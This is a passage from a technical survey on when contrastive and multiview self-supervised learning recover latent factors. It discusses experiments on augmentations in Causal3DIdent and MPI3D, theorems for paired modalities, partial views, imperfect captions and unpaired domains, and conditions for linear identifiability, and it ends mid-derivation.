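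The factors and images may not fit the model either. The proofs assume that the factors are continuous, but an object's category is discrete. They also assume that the renderer could have produced every view, but an operation on pixels can create images that it could not. Such an operation may introduce regularities that both views share, and the encoder can then store those instead of the intended content.

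*Understanding Latent Correlation-Based Multiview Learning and Self-Supervision* (2021) proves a parallel result for methods that maximise the correlation between the embeddings of two views: they recover the shared factors up to an invertible map. It also addresses finite data by analysing how many samples this approach needs, which it presents as the first such analysis for unsupervised learning from several views under a nonlinear mixture model. The result requires the shared and private factors to be independent, so it does not cover the case where style depends on content, which von Kügelgen and colleagues set out to include.

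## Which image factors do real augmentations leave unchanged?

The theorems assume that the second view comes from changing latent factors. Engineers who train on photographs can only change pixels, and which factors a pixel operation affects is often unclear. A crop, for example, moves the object within the frame, enlarges it when the image is scaled back to full size, and may cut part of it off. To see how much this difference matters, von Kügelgen and colleagues built a dataset with known factors and trained encoders on it with both kinds of view.

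### The Causal3DIdent experiment

Each image in the Causal3DIdent dataset shows one coloured object above a coloured ground, under a coloured spotlight. The object belongs to one of seven classes: teapot, hare, dragon, cow, armadillo, horse or head. Ten continuous factors set the rest of the scene: the object's position (three numbers), its rotation (three angles), three hues (object, background and spotlight), and the spotlight's position on a half-circle around the scene.

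The class and the three properties of the surroundings are independent of each other, but the object's rotation, position and hue all depend on its class. Its position also depends on where the spotlight is, and for some classes its hue also depends on the surrounding hues. Hares, for example, tend to blend in. The published sampling rules imply that class alone explains about 0.3 of the variance in object hue and in each rotation angle, so an embedding that held only the class would score an $R^2$ of about 0.3 on those factors.

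Von Kügelgen and colleagues used InfoNCE to train a ResNet18 encoder, a standard convolutional network, with eight outputs. They made the training pairs by colour distortion, by crops with random flips, or by quarter turns. Large crops kept at least 80% of the image's area, and small crops could keep as little as 8%. For comparison, they also made pairs by changing the latent factors directly. From the embedding, a linear classifier predicted the class and kernel ridge regression predicted the other factors. The table gives accuracy for the class, where guessing scores 0.14, and $R^2$ for the other factors.

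| How the views differ | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Spotlight hue | Background hue | Object rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Direct change of hues | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
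| Direct change of positions | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Image rotation | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Direct change of rotations | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
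| Direct change of positions and hues | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.34 |

With colour distortion, the embedding lost the hues but kept a fair amount of information about the object's position. Large crops preserved the hues of the background and the object, but not position or rotation, and image rotation gave much the same result. With small crops, the embedding kept only the background hue, and class accuracy was no better than guessing.

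None of these operations changes an object's class, so class should be content in every row. It was content when the latents were changed directly, and the classifier was always right. With pixel augmentations, class could be recovered reliably only when crops and colour distortion were used together.

But the direct changes did not preserve all the content. Spotlight hue should survive when only positions change, but it scored 0.00. When only hues changed, rotation scored 0.30, which is what class alone would give. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suspect that there were too few negatives, so the encoder could pick out the partner from some of the content and the rest was redundant. Part of the loss occurred in the last layer. After direct hue changes, one coordinate of the object's position scored 0.15 in the output but 0.88 in the 100-number layer before it.

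The direct changes may also have been imprecise. Von Kügelgen and colleagues picked new factor values and then used the closest image in the dataset, which can differ slightly in factors that were supposed to stay fixed. These small differences would make continuous factors less useful for matching views, but would leave the class unchanged.

### Why a single augmentation loses the class

Two crops of one image nearly always have the same background hue, and few of the other candidate images share it, so an encoder that reads only this hue can match the two crops most of the time. *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (2026) describes the general problem that encoding the low-level statistics of the two views is enough to satisfy the objective unless strong augmentations change those statistics. Under the theorem, an ideal encoder with eight outputs would store the class as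 well as the hue, but training led to an easier solution.

Colour distortion removes that solution but creates images that the renderer could not have produced. The renderer gives each surface a single hue, whereas colour distortion produces combinations of colours that typically take three numbers to describe. The two views may therefore share new regularities, which the encoder can store instead of the class.

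Pixel operations also change several factors together. A quarter turn of the image, for example, rotates an object near the left edge and moves it to the top or bottom edge. This breaks the condition that styles can vary separately. The effect is visible in the table, where spotlight position scored 0.90 after direct changes to the object's rotation but 0.23 after image rotation.

Crops and colour distortion work together because each removes the easy cue that the other leaves. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' scores don't support their conclusion that the combination isolates class as the only content variable. With small crops and colour distortion, spotlight position still scored 0.93, and the probe cannot have inferred it from class because the two are independent. Spotlight position may survive because cropping doesn't relight the object, so much of the shading remains (although the random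 flips mirror it). Rotation scored 0.56, well above the 0.3 that class explains. Hue is the only group of factors that the combination clearly discarded.

Adding an augmentation can also bring back information that the others had removed. When von Kügelgen and colleagues added quarter turns to small crops and colour distortion, class accuracy stayed at 1.00, but the embedding again encoded the background hue.

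### Do these results hold elsewhere?

Von Kügelgen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Barlow Twins and found the same main pattern. Colour distortion alone gave a class accuracy of 0.48, and large crops alone gave 0.17. Combining colour distortion with crops gave 0.87 for large crops and 0.81 for small ones, both lower than with InfoNCE. In the small-crop combination, background hue, which InfoNCE had discarded, scored 0.85. Increasing the weight on decorrelation tenfold lowered the hue score to 0.16 and raised class accuracy to 0.99. The two runs used the same augmentations, so augmentations alone don't determine what the encoder keeps. Even direct changes to position gave a class accuracy of only 0.88 or 0.89 with this loss.

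The experiments also included real photographs from MPI3D-real, a dataset of over a million images of objects that a robotic arm moves, with every factor recorded. Colour distortion again suppressed colour. Background colour scored 0.09, compared with 1.00 under crops alone. Colour distortion kept more of the object's horizontal position (0.60) than large crops (0.37) or small crops (0.21) did. Camera height scored 1.00 under every augmentation, so cropping does not remove all geometric information.

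This is weaker evidence than the rendered scenes provide. The images are only 64 pixels wide, the encoder was a smaller network, and there was no comparison with direct latent changes. Object shape, the factor closest to class, scored almost zero in every self-supervised run. But even a network trained with labels on the original images reached only 0.25, so the experiment can't show whether the augmentations preserve shape.

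Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, later reran the single-augmentation experiments on Causal3DIdent. Class accuracy was close to the original results for small crops (0.14), large crops (0.26) and rotations (0.29), but colour jitter alone gave 0.90, compared with 0.42 originally. The 2021 version also removed colour entirely from some images, which may explain part of the difference. Rusak and colleagues regard the high score as a limitation of the dataset, because training with colour jitter alone cut accuracy from 90.9% to 48.6% on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy drops similarly on larger photographs. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites the original experiments with SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, in which accuracy was 18.8% with colour distortion alone and 56.3% with cropping added.

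Cropping alone may not always fail. *A Theoretical Characterization of Optimal Data Augmentations in Self-Supervised Learning* (Feigin, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2024) cites a 2024 experiment in which cropping alone produced state-of-the-art representations, given enough data. It also proves, for kernel models, that one suitably chosen transformation can make training produce any desired representation, and that the right transformation depends on the architecture. The choice of augmentations therefore doesn't determine by itself which factors are preserved.

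### How far pixel changes are from latent changes

In the comparisons above, several things often changed at once. Rusak and colleagues isolated the effect of the views by using a generator of handwritten digits with ten latent factors and keeping the encoder and training procedure fixed. They trained with AnInfoNCE, their variant of InfoNCE that learns a separate alignment weight for each coordinate. A linear probe recovered the factors perfectly when they created the views by changing the latents, but the $R^2$ fell to 0.44 when they used standard augmentations such as crops and blur.

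Rusak and colleagues then looked at where augmented digits fall in the latent space of a generator trained on such images. The factors of augmented pairs did not follow the distribution that existing proofs often assume, in which the second view's factors scatter around those of the first in a single cluster. They sometimes formed two separate clusters. The researchers know of no identifiability theorem that covers this case.

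### What current image encoders keep

Ordinary photographs aren't labelled with pose or lighting, so tests on large encoders use properties that researchers can add themselves or read from the image file. Rusak and colleagues trained linear probes to detect whether an image had undergone each training augmentation, where guessing scores 50%. The probes averaged 57.7% for an InfoNCE encoder trained on CIFAR10 and 74.4% for one trained on ImageNet, where they detected the removal of colour 98.7% of the time. At the output of the projection head, where the loss applies, the ImageNet average was only 53.0%. The encoder features that people use can therefore keep a lot of information about styles that the training objective penalises.

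*Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) similarly concludes that embeddings retain some information about visible colour. Linear probes on five frozen encoders, including the widely used self-supervised model DINOv2, predicted colour less well when the images were greyscale. The probes could still predict an object's usual colour from these images, presumably because the encoders recognised the object.

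Other properties are content because nobody varies them. Both views of a photograph come from the same file, so they share traces of its camera and compression history unless an augmentation disturbs them. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, looked for such traces in 47 frozen encoders. Models that learn by matching images to captions, such as CLIP, kept the most. With some of these models, a linear classifier could identify the level of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing with over 80% accuracy. Self-supervised models generally kept the least, though the gap was narrower for camera properties, and a self-supervised model scored highest on some of those.

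Ramos and colleagues suspected that strong augmentations explained the difference. When they trained an image-caption model with and without augmentations, the augmentations did reduce the traces. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues then added and removed augmentations one at a time (*Invisible Shortcuts*, 2026). Blur reduced sensitivity to processing but had little effect on camera traces. Colour jitter, blur and greyscale conversion together greatly reduced both, and DINOv2 uses the same set. The ablation used a ResNet50 trained with labels, so it doesn't show how the augmentations interact with a self-supervised loss. The DINO models are still not fully invariant to these traces, which Stojnić and colleagues attribute to the traces being useful for matching two views of one image.

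### Auditing an augmentation set

An engineer can find out what a set of augmentations does by repeating the Causal3DIdent experiment with the encoder and loss intended for the real task. The first step is to list the factors that later tasks will need, which takes domain knowledge. Feigin and colleagues give the example of brain scans, where cropping out part of a tumour can change the diagnosis.

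The engineer next needs a dataset that records those factors. Causal3DIdent has only seven objects, but larger datasets now exist. 3DIEBench, from *Self-supervised learning of Split Invariant Equivariant representations* (2023), has about 2.5 million renderings of 52,472 objects in 55 classes, with known rotation, light colour and floor colour. *MAPS* (2026) provides 2,618 object models and a tool that renders them on demand. The tool sets nine factors independently: four for the camera, three for the light and two for the background. With such a tool, the engineer can make direct latent changes exactly instead of using the closest existing image.

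The engineer then trains one encoder with the full set of augmentations, one with each augmentation alone and one with each left out, using several random seeds. The full set needs its own test because combinations can have unexpected effects, as the quarter turns did. For reference, the engineer also trains an encoder using direct changes to the latents. If a factor can be recovered after training with the direct change but not with the matching pixel operation, the operation is probably the cause.

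To predict the factors, von Kügelgen and colleagues fitted kernel ridge regression to 20,480 standardised embeddings, tuned it by cross-validation and scored it on separate data. A linear probe is worth fitting as well, because after training with small crops, background hue scored 1.00 with the kernel probe but only 0.17 with a linear one.

Each score needs a floor and a ceiling:

1. The floor is how well the other factors in the embedding predict this one. In Causal3DIdent, an object-hue score of 0.30 means that the encoder has probably kept only the class.
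2. The ceiling is what a network trained with labels can recover from the augmented images. On MPI3D-real, the ceiling for object colour fell from 0.90 on the original images to 0.45 after crops and colour distortion.

A low ceiling means the images themselves no longer show the factor clearly. If the ceiling is high but the score is near the floor, the encoder has discarded a factor it could have kept.

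When a necessary factor is missing, the simplest fix is to weaken or drop the augmentation responsible and run the audit again. Another option is to give the network the known change as an extra input. In *seq-JEPA* (2025), all five methods of this kind compared on 3DIEBench kept colour, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.94, but lost some class accuracy. Augmentations can also help separate factors. In Smith's experiments on dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, augmentations aimed at known factors made individual coordinates correspond more closely to individual factors, even though the learner had no information about which augmentation went with which coordinate.

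Rendered scenes lack the effects of real cameras and compression, so the last checks should use real images. The engineer can save copies of the same photographs at several JPEG qualities and test whether a linear probe can tell them apart. Converting the test images to greyscale is an even easier check. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) applied it to robot-control models, which were not self-supervised. Without colour, the ordinary model's success rate fell to nearly zero, while a model trained with simple augmentations did almost as well as before. The second model had stopped using colour, which was not apparent from its normal test scores because the standard tasks rarely require a robot to distinguish objects of the same shape by colour.

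## What is recovered when the views come from different sources?

An engineer who augments a photograph chooses which factors change between the views. But no one chooses which factors are shared by views from different sources, such as a photograph and its caption, or an X-ray and a blood test from the same patient. Each of these views has its own renderer and contains information that the other lacks. Content is still whatever the views have in common, so pairing the same photograph with a different view changes the content.

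### Two modalities

Daunhawer and colleagues extended the two-view theorem to this case in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*. Their model is

$$x_1=f_1(c,s,m_1),\qquad x_2=f_2(c,\tilde s,m_2).$$

Content $c$ and style $s$ affect both views, as before, while the private factors $m_1$ and $m_2$ each affect only one. For a captioned photograph, the object's shape might be content, and its colour might be style because the caption's word for it only roughly matches the hue. The camera angle would be private to the photograph and the phrasing private to the caption.

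Each kind of data gets its own encoder. Both encoders output $n_c$ numbers between 0 and 1, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_1(x_1)-g_2(x_2)\rVert-\tfrac12\big[H(g_1(x_1))+H(g_2(x_2))\big].$$

Both encoders then provably block-identify content. The theorem no longer requires a single renderer, and it allows private factors if they are independent of everything else. The other conditions still apply, including that the factors are continuous and the number of content factors is known.

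Private factors are easier to exclude than style. Suppose the image encoder outputs $c+0.5m_1$, where $m_1$ is a standard normal private factor, and the text encoder outputs $c$. The expected squared disagreement is 0.25, and the text encoder cannot reduce it by also encoding $m_1$, because the caption contains no information about $m_1$. The rest of the proof follows the two-view argument and likewise guarantees only local recovery of content, as the counterexample from Cai and colleagues shows.

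In a simulation with five content factors, five style factors and five private factors per view, content scored an $R^2$ of at least 0.95 in every setting and private factors scored 0.00. Style scored 0.00 when all factors were independent, 0.56 when the factors within each group were correlated, and 0.87 when style depended on content instead.

Daunhawer and colleagues tested whether the encoder had stored style or the probe had inferred it from content. They shuffled content among the test examples before rendering them, so that style no longer followed from content. Where style had depended on content, its score fell to 0.03, so the encoder had not stored it. Where the factors within each group were correlated, style still scored 0.50, so those encoders had stored some style, even though they had trained ten times as long as in the main simulation. This was probably because correlated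 content again left spare capacity in the embedding.

The experiment with images and text used rendered scenes like those in Causal3DIdent, with generated captions. Each caption gave the object's correct shape and its rough position (left, centre or right, and top, middle or bottom). Its colour name came from a randomly chosen palette of 10, 148 or 949 names. Content was easy to predict once the embedding had three or four dimensions. With more dimensions the encoders also stored colour, but they mostly discarded the image's private factors at every embedding size. Phrasing is private to the text, so under the theorem the embedding should not contain it, yet a probe could tell which of five phrasings a caption used with 48–80% accuracy, where guessing would give 20%.

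Daunhawer and colleagues blame discrete factors, which the theorem doesn't allow. Shape and position have only $7\times3\times3=63$ combinations, so an embedding that held content alone would take at most 63 values. These cannot fill a cube evenly, so the training objective rewards extra variation of any kind. Their simulations fit this explanation. Discrete style and private factors did no harm when content was continuous, but when content was discrete with few classes, the encoders stored a lot of style. In a further test on pairs of rendered images with only continuous factors, the encoders discarded style and private factors at every embedding size, except for style that was predictable from content.

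The theorem also doesn't specify how to find $n_c$. Daunhawer and colleagues tried to estimate it by plotting the loss on held-out data against the size of the embedding and looking for a bend. In the simulation, the bend was at five, the correct number. For the captioned images, the plot gave only a range of two to four, and the correct number is three.

### Many views that each show some of the factors

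*Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, by Yao and colleagues, drops the idea that one pair of views defines content once and for all. View $k$ shows only a subset $S_k$ of the factors, through its own invertible renderer. For any set $V$ of views, content consists of the factors that all of them show:

$$C=\bigcap_{k\in V}S_k .$$

Training one encoder per view block-identifies $C$ when the loss aligns every pair of embeddings and includes an entropy term for each embedding. This result also removes the independence condition on private factors (those that appear in only one view), since it allows all the factors to depend on each other. However, it requires the views to record the same thing at the same time.

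Suppose three roadside sensors record five factors of a passing vehicle: (1) colour, (2) shape, (3) position, (4) speed and (5) engine size. The camera captures factors {1,2,3}, the radar {2,3,4} and the microphone {3,4,5}.

| Sensors trained together | Shared factors | What the embedding identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and radar | {2,3} | Shape and position as one block, possibly mixed |
| Radar and microphone | {3,4} | Position and speed as one block, possibly mixed |
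| Camera and microphone | {3} | Position alone, up to an invertible one-variable map |
| All three | {3} | Position alone, now readable from the radar as well |

The camera and microphone isolate a single factor because they have the least in common. Colour and engine size each affect only one sensor, so neither is ever content.

Position could still be recovered if the camera and microphone had never recorded the same vehicle. The *intersection rule* is that if two blocks of factors are identified, so are the factors they have in common. It holds because the two learned embeddings, one of {2,3} and one of {3,4}, can be treated as a new pair of views. Each is an invertible function of its own factors, and the two share only position, so the theorem applies again.

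A *complement rule* recovers what is left of a block after removing the intersection, if the two parts are independent. For example, if a vehicle's shape is independent of its position, the block {2,3} and the known position together determine shape. The rule also recovers factors that only one sensor picks up, such as colour, if colour is independent of shape and position together. It can't recover engine size if vehicles with bigger engines go faster. Under similar independence conditions, a *union rule* merges two overlapping blocks into one.

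Yao and colleagues state the complement rule for remainders of any size, but independence is enough only when a single factor remains. Suppose the remainder is two independent standard normal factors. Rotating them by an angle that depends on position gives another pair of independent standard normal factors. The new pair is also independent of position and explains the data equally well, but computing either pair from the other requires knowing the position.

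Training separate encoders for every subset of views soon takes a lot of compute, because three views have four subsets with at least two members and ten views have 1,013. A second theorem therefore uses a single encoder per view, with as many outputs as the view has factors, and a learned on-off mask for each subset that selects which outputs to align. Among the solutions that align perfectly, the training objective rewards the masks that keep the most outputs, so the engineer has to know how many factors each view has but not how many the views share.

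In the road example, the radar encoder has three outputs. The masks for the camera and the microphone each keep two of them, so they must overlap. An output kept by both masks can depend only on factors in both {2,3} and {3,4}, which leaves factor 3, position. Fitting several blocks into one embedding forces the network to separate them.

In theory this requires an exact search over masks, which is hard with finite data. In practice Yao and colleagues suggest approximating the masks or tuning the block sizes. They supplied the correct masks in their main experiment with images and text, which used two images and a caption for each scene. A single training run matched the earlier results of both von Kügelgen and colleagues on image pairs and Daunhawer and colleagues on images with captions.

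They also tested whether overlapping blocks separate individual factors, using a disentanglement score that is 1 when each coordinate responds to only one factor. Their method scored 0.42 on photographs from MPI3D and 0.30 on rendered scenes, against 0.11 and 0.09 for Ada-GVAE, which learns by reconstructing images. They suspect their method did better because it doesn't have to reconstruct complex images. Even so, 0.42 is far from the complete separation that the theory allows.

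By the same reasoning, an engineer who can control $d$ factors can isolate each one by making $d$ copies of a scene and changing a different factor in each. For example, the $d-1$ copies that keep the original colour have only colour in common. Yao and colleagues use this argument to explain an earlier result by Ahuja and colleagues (2022).

### Captions that leave things out or get them wrong

The captions considered so far describe content reliably. Real captions mention only a few properties of an image and sometimes get them wrong. Cai and colleagues model these two faults separately. Under *selection bias*, the caption omits some factors, for example by giving a cat's colour but not its size. Under *perturbation bias*, it may replace some values, for example by describing a black cat as red.

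A factor that captions omit appears only in the image, so it behaves like a private factor. A factor that captions sometimes get wrong behaves like style. Cai and colleagues proved that ideal training excludes both and locally recovers the factors that captions always state correctly. This holds however the factors that captions can describe depend on each other. Collecting more captions of the same kind doesn't help recover the excluded factors, because the ideal solution depends on how captions relate to images, not on how many there are.

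They simulated ten such factors. The captions mentioned the first eight but sometimes distorted the first two, so six were described reliably. When the factors were independent, those six scored at least 0.95 and the other four at most 0.01. When the factors were correlated, the other four scored between 0.53 and 0.68, because a probe can partly infer them from the six. Experiments with MPI3D photographs and Causal3DIdent scenes gave the same overall pattern.

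In the theorem, a factor is lost even if captions rarely misstate it. The experiments tested only frequent errors: the simulation distorted a value three times out of four, and the MPI3D captions used a newly drawn value nine times out of ten. Rare errors should matter much less. The earlier calculation for a spare coordinate gave a best scale of $1/\sqrt{2v}$ for a style whose mean squared change is $v$. If colour is a standard normal variable and one caption in a hundred replaces it with an independent value, then $v=0.02$ and the encoder would store colour at five times its natural scale. Occasional errors therefore remove colour only if the embedding has no spare coordinates.

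Omission is probably the more important fault in practice. Cai and colleagues searched the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of images and text from the web, for 146 visual concepts. On average, a colour appeared in 2.16% of captions, a type of photo processing in 0.0118% and a stereotype in 0.0003%. Two models trained on this collection recognised animals and objects better than emotions and personality traits, which captions rarely mention. This is weak evidence for the theory, because emotions are also harder to see and the counts don't measure how often captions omitted a concept that was present in the image.

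An engineer can also leave factors out of captions on purpose. Deleting colour words, for example, makes colour private to the image and is far easier than recolouring every photograph. In the simulation, captions that covered more factors gave better predictions on data like the training data, but when the distribution of two factors shifted at test time, leaving out suitably chosen factors made a classifier more accurate.

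### Domains without pairs

Often there are no pairs at all. A laboratory may have measurements of two groups of cells, or a museum may have photographs and paintings of different landscapes. Each example carries a label for its *domain*, the collection it came from, but has no partner in the other domains. The usual model is

$$x^{(n)}=g(c,s^{(n)}),\qquad c\sim p_c,\qquad s^{(n)}\sim p_s^{(n)} .$$

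The same renderer $g$ generates the observations in every domain. Content is now defined as the factors whose distribution is the same in all domains, and style as the factors whose distribution differs. If one hospital treats sicker patients than another, for example, the severity of their illness is style, even if it is what the doctors want to know.

Without pairs, there are no matching examples to align, so the engineer instead trains a generator with a shared content distribution and a separate style distribution for each domain, until its output matches the data in every domain. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence*, by Timilsina and colleagues, follows earlier work in assuming that the domains vary enough. This means that at least two domains must give different probabilities to any set of content-style combinations that occurs in every domain and does not depend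 on content alone.

The proof that this condition identifies content is short. Suppose the learned content depended on hue. Then some range of its values would correspond to a set of combinations of the true factors that involves hue, and by assumption two domains would give that set different probabilities. But the model gives learned content the same distribution in every domain, so learned content cannot depend on hue.

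Two domains are often too few. Suppose the domains differ only in that objects in one have a higher average hue and a higher average saturation, by the same amount. Hue minus saturation then has the same distribution in both domains, so a model can treat it as content. Taken literally, the condition is impossible to meet with finitely many domains and continuous styles, because a theorem of Lyapunov guarantees a set of styles that has probability one half in every domain. The argument requires only the weaker condition that no learned content can depend on style and still have the same distribution in every domain.

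Style is harder to recover because a model can replace hue with a mixture of hue and shape and still reproduce the data. Most earlier results prevent this by assuming independence. According to Timilsina and colleagues, *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (Kong and colleagues, 2022) requires all factors to be independent of one another. *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (Shrestha and Fu, 2025) requires only that content as a block is independent of style. Yan and colleagues (2023) instead assume that content and style affect separate features of the data.

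Timilsina and colleagues replace these assumptions with *differential independence*. A small change in content moves the image in some direction in pixel space, as does a small change in style, and they assume that these directions are always perpendicular. A two-pixel image shows how this differs from the other assumptions:

$$x=(c\cos s,\ c\sin s),\qquad c>0 .$$

Increasing $c$ moves the image along $(\cos s,\sin s)$, and increasing $s$ moves it along $(-c\sin s,\ c\cos s)$. The dot product of these directions is zero, even though both factors affect both pixels and may be correlated. Suppose another model uses $\hat s=s+c$ as its style. Increasing $c$ while holding $\hat s$ fixed then requires reducing $s$. The dot product of this model's content and style directions is therefore $-c^2$, so the assumption rules the model out.

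The general proof works in the same way. Learned content depends only on true content, so the true and learned models have the same style directions. In both models, the content directions are all the directions perpendicular to the style directions, so they are also the same. Changing only true content therefore leaves learned style unchanged, which means learned style depends only on true style. The proof requires each style factor to move the image in its own direction.

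If the directions are only roughly perpendicular, content is still identified but some of it can leak into the learned style. Timilsina and colleagues bound this leak in terms of how far the directions are from perpendicular and how strongly each group of factors affects the image. For large images, they train a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network, trained to detect generated images, classifies as real. They estimate the angles using random directions, which avoids computing every derivative.

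Unlike independence, this assumption depends on the units of measurement. Doubling the second pixel in the example changes the dot product from zero to $3c\sin s\cos s$, although the image contains the same information. A change of colour space or contrast could also make the assumption true or false for real photographs. The theorems for paired views, by contrast, still apply after any smooth invertible change to the observations.

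The table compares the settings. For paired views, "recovers" means local recovery unless a further condition rules out maps that fold content onto itself.

| Setting | Data needed | Recovers | Independent factors? | Decoder? | Known dimensions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two modalities (Daunhawer and colleagues) | Pairs | Content | Private factors only | No | Content |
| Partial views (Yao and colleagues) | Simultaneous views | Shared block of every subset, and intersections | Only for complements and unions | No | Shared block, or total for each view |
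| Imperfect captions (Cai and colleagues) | Image-caption pairs | Factors that captions always state correctly | Only those that captions never describe | No | Reliable factors |
| Unpaired domains (Kong and colleagues) | Domain labels | Content and style | All factors | Yes | Yes |
| Unpaired domains (Shrestha and Fu) | Domain labels | Content and style | Content from style | Yes | No |
| Unpaired domains (Timilsina and colleagues) | Domain labels | Content and style | No, but perpendicular effects | Yes | Yes |

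## When can a linear map read the factors from an embedding?

Most of the theorems so far recover content only up to an unknown invertible map, which a linear probe may not be able to undo. In the earlier example, where $c$ is standard normal and the embedding is $c^3$, the best linear prediction of $c$ has the slope

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[c\cdot c^3]}{\mathbb{E}[(c^3)^2]}=\frac{3}{15}=0.2,$$

and its $R^2$ is only 0.60. The errors are systematic. The probe predicts 0.2 when $c$ is 1, 1.6 when $c$ is 2 and 5.4 when $c$ is 3, and more labels would not help because 0.2 is already the best slope. But $c^3$ is positive exactly when $c$ is, so a linear classifier with its threshold at zero reads the sign of $c$ perfectly. High accuracy on a classification task is therefore poor evidence that the embedding is linear in the factors.

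With two content factors, the distortion can be much worse. One experiment in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) uses a map that rotates each point of the plane about the origin by an angle of $\pi$ times its distance from the origin, so straight lines through the origin become spirals. If an embedding did this to two independent standard normal factors, it would still be invertible and its values would still be standard normal, but linear regression would recover the factors with an $R^2$ of only about 0.01.

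If content is identical in both views, any function of it is identical too, so alignment can't rule out either embedding. The results below assume instead that the factors fluctuate between views. The difference between the two views' embeddings then depends on how the encoder stretches and bends the factors, and for some kinds of fluctuation only a linear embedding minimises the loss. Factors that fluctuate are not strictly content, because their values are only similar in the two views.

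### Contrastive learning on a sphere

Zimmermann and colleagues proved the first result of this kind for InfoNCE in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*. They assume that the latent factors form a vector $z$ spread evenly over the unit sphere, and that the factors of the second view scatter around it with density

$$p(\tilde z\mid z)\propto e^{\kappa z^\top\tilde z}.$$

This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a Gaussian bump on the surface of the sphere, and a larger $\kappa$ makes the bump narrower. As before, let $h$ be the map from the true factors to the embedding. The proof has three steps:

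1. As the number of negatives grows, InfoNCE converges, apart from constants, to the cross-entropy between the true distribution of the partner and the one implied by the encoder, which is proportional to $e^{h(z)^\top h(\tilde z)/\tau}$.
2. Cross-entropy is smallest when the two distributions are equal. If the encoder can scale its outputs to the right length, this means that $h(z)^\top h(\tilde z)=\tau\kappa\,z^\top\tilde z$ for every pair.
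3. A map that preserves dot products up to a constant factor is linear. To see this, take perpendicular unit vectors $e_1,\dots,e_N$. Their embeddings are also perpendicular and have equal lengths, so they can serve as axes for the embedding space. The position of $h(z)$ along axis $i$ is then proportional to $z^\top e_i=z_i$, which gives $h(z)=\sum_i z_i\,h(e_i)$.

The encoder therefore recovers the factors up to a rotation, possibly a reflection, and a change of scale. The spiral fails at step 2, because it changes the dot products between points at different distances from the origin. (On the sphere itself all distances are equal, but a similar twist that depends on latitude would fail for the same reason.)

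Zimmermann and colleagues proved a similar result for factors spread evenly over a box or another convex shape. The embedding then recovers the factors up to an affine map, provided that the loss uses the same measure of distance as the distribution of the fluctuations.

In tests of the theory on ten-dimensional latent vectors, with a random neural network as the renderer, the linear $R^2$ was 0.994 when the assumptions held. It stayed between 0.98 and 0.999 when the factors or their fluctuations didn't follow the assumed distribution, while a linear probe on the raw observations scored between 0.62 and 0.68. But recovery broke down when the factors as a whole were more tightly concentrated than the partners around their originals. A true partner is then no closer than a random example, so the encoder can't distinguish positives from negatives.

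Reizinger and colleagues, in their position paper, call it unrealistic to assume that the factors fluctuate equally in all directions. AnInfoNCE allows for unequal fluctuations by giving each coordinate its own weight.

### Class labels as reference points

A different argument for linearity needs no assumptions about latent factors. Roeder, Metz and Kingma, in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020), study models that assign a label $y$ to an input $x$ with log-probability

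$$\log p(y\mid x)=\eta(x)^\top t(y)-A(x).$$

Here $\eta(x)$ is the embedding of the input, $t(y)$ is a vector for the label, and $A(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Ordinary classifiers have this form, with the weights of the last layer as label vectors. So do next-token language models and InfoNCE, although in InfoNCE the "label" is the correct partner.

Suppose that two trained models assign the same probabilities. Subtracting the log-probability of a reference label $y_0$ removes $A(x)$ and leaves

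$$\eta(x)^\top\big[t(y)-t(y_0)\big]=\eta'(x)^\top\big[t'(y)-t'(y_0)\big].$$

Each label $y$ gives one linear equation. If the embeddings have $N$ dimensions and there are $N$ labels with linearly independent differences $t(y)-t(y_0)$, solving the equations gives $\eta(x)=B\,\eta'(x)$, with the same matrix $B$ for every input.

The two embeddings are therefore linearly related to each other, but neither need be linear in the true factors, since both could contain the same spiral. In Nelson and colleagues' terms, the result is statistical rather than structural identifiability. In experiments, Roeder and colleagues found that embeddings from different training runs came closer to being linearly related as the models and datasets grew.

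The argument covers only the layer just before the label scores. Nelson and colleagues extend it to earlier layers. If the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most $1+L$, two runs agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error proportional to $\sqrt{2L+L^2}$. The error grows quickly at first, and increasing $L$ from 0.01 to 0.1 roughly triples it.

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, connect the embedding to the true factors by adding a model of how the data arise. Each class $i$ has a unit vector $v_i$, and the latent vectors of its members follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution around it. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

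$$\log\frac{P(i\mid z)}{P(j\mid z)}=\kappa\,(v_i-v_j)^\top z .$$

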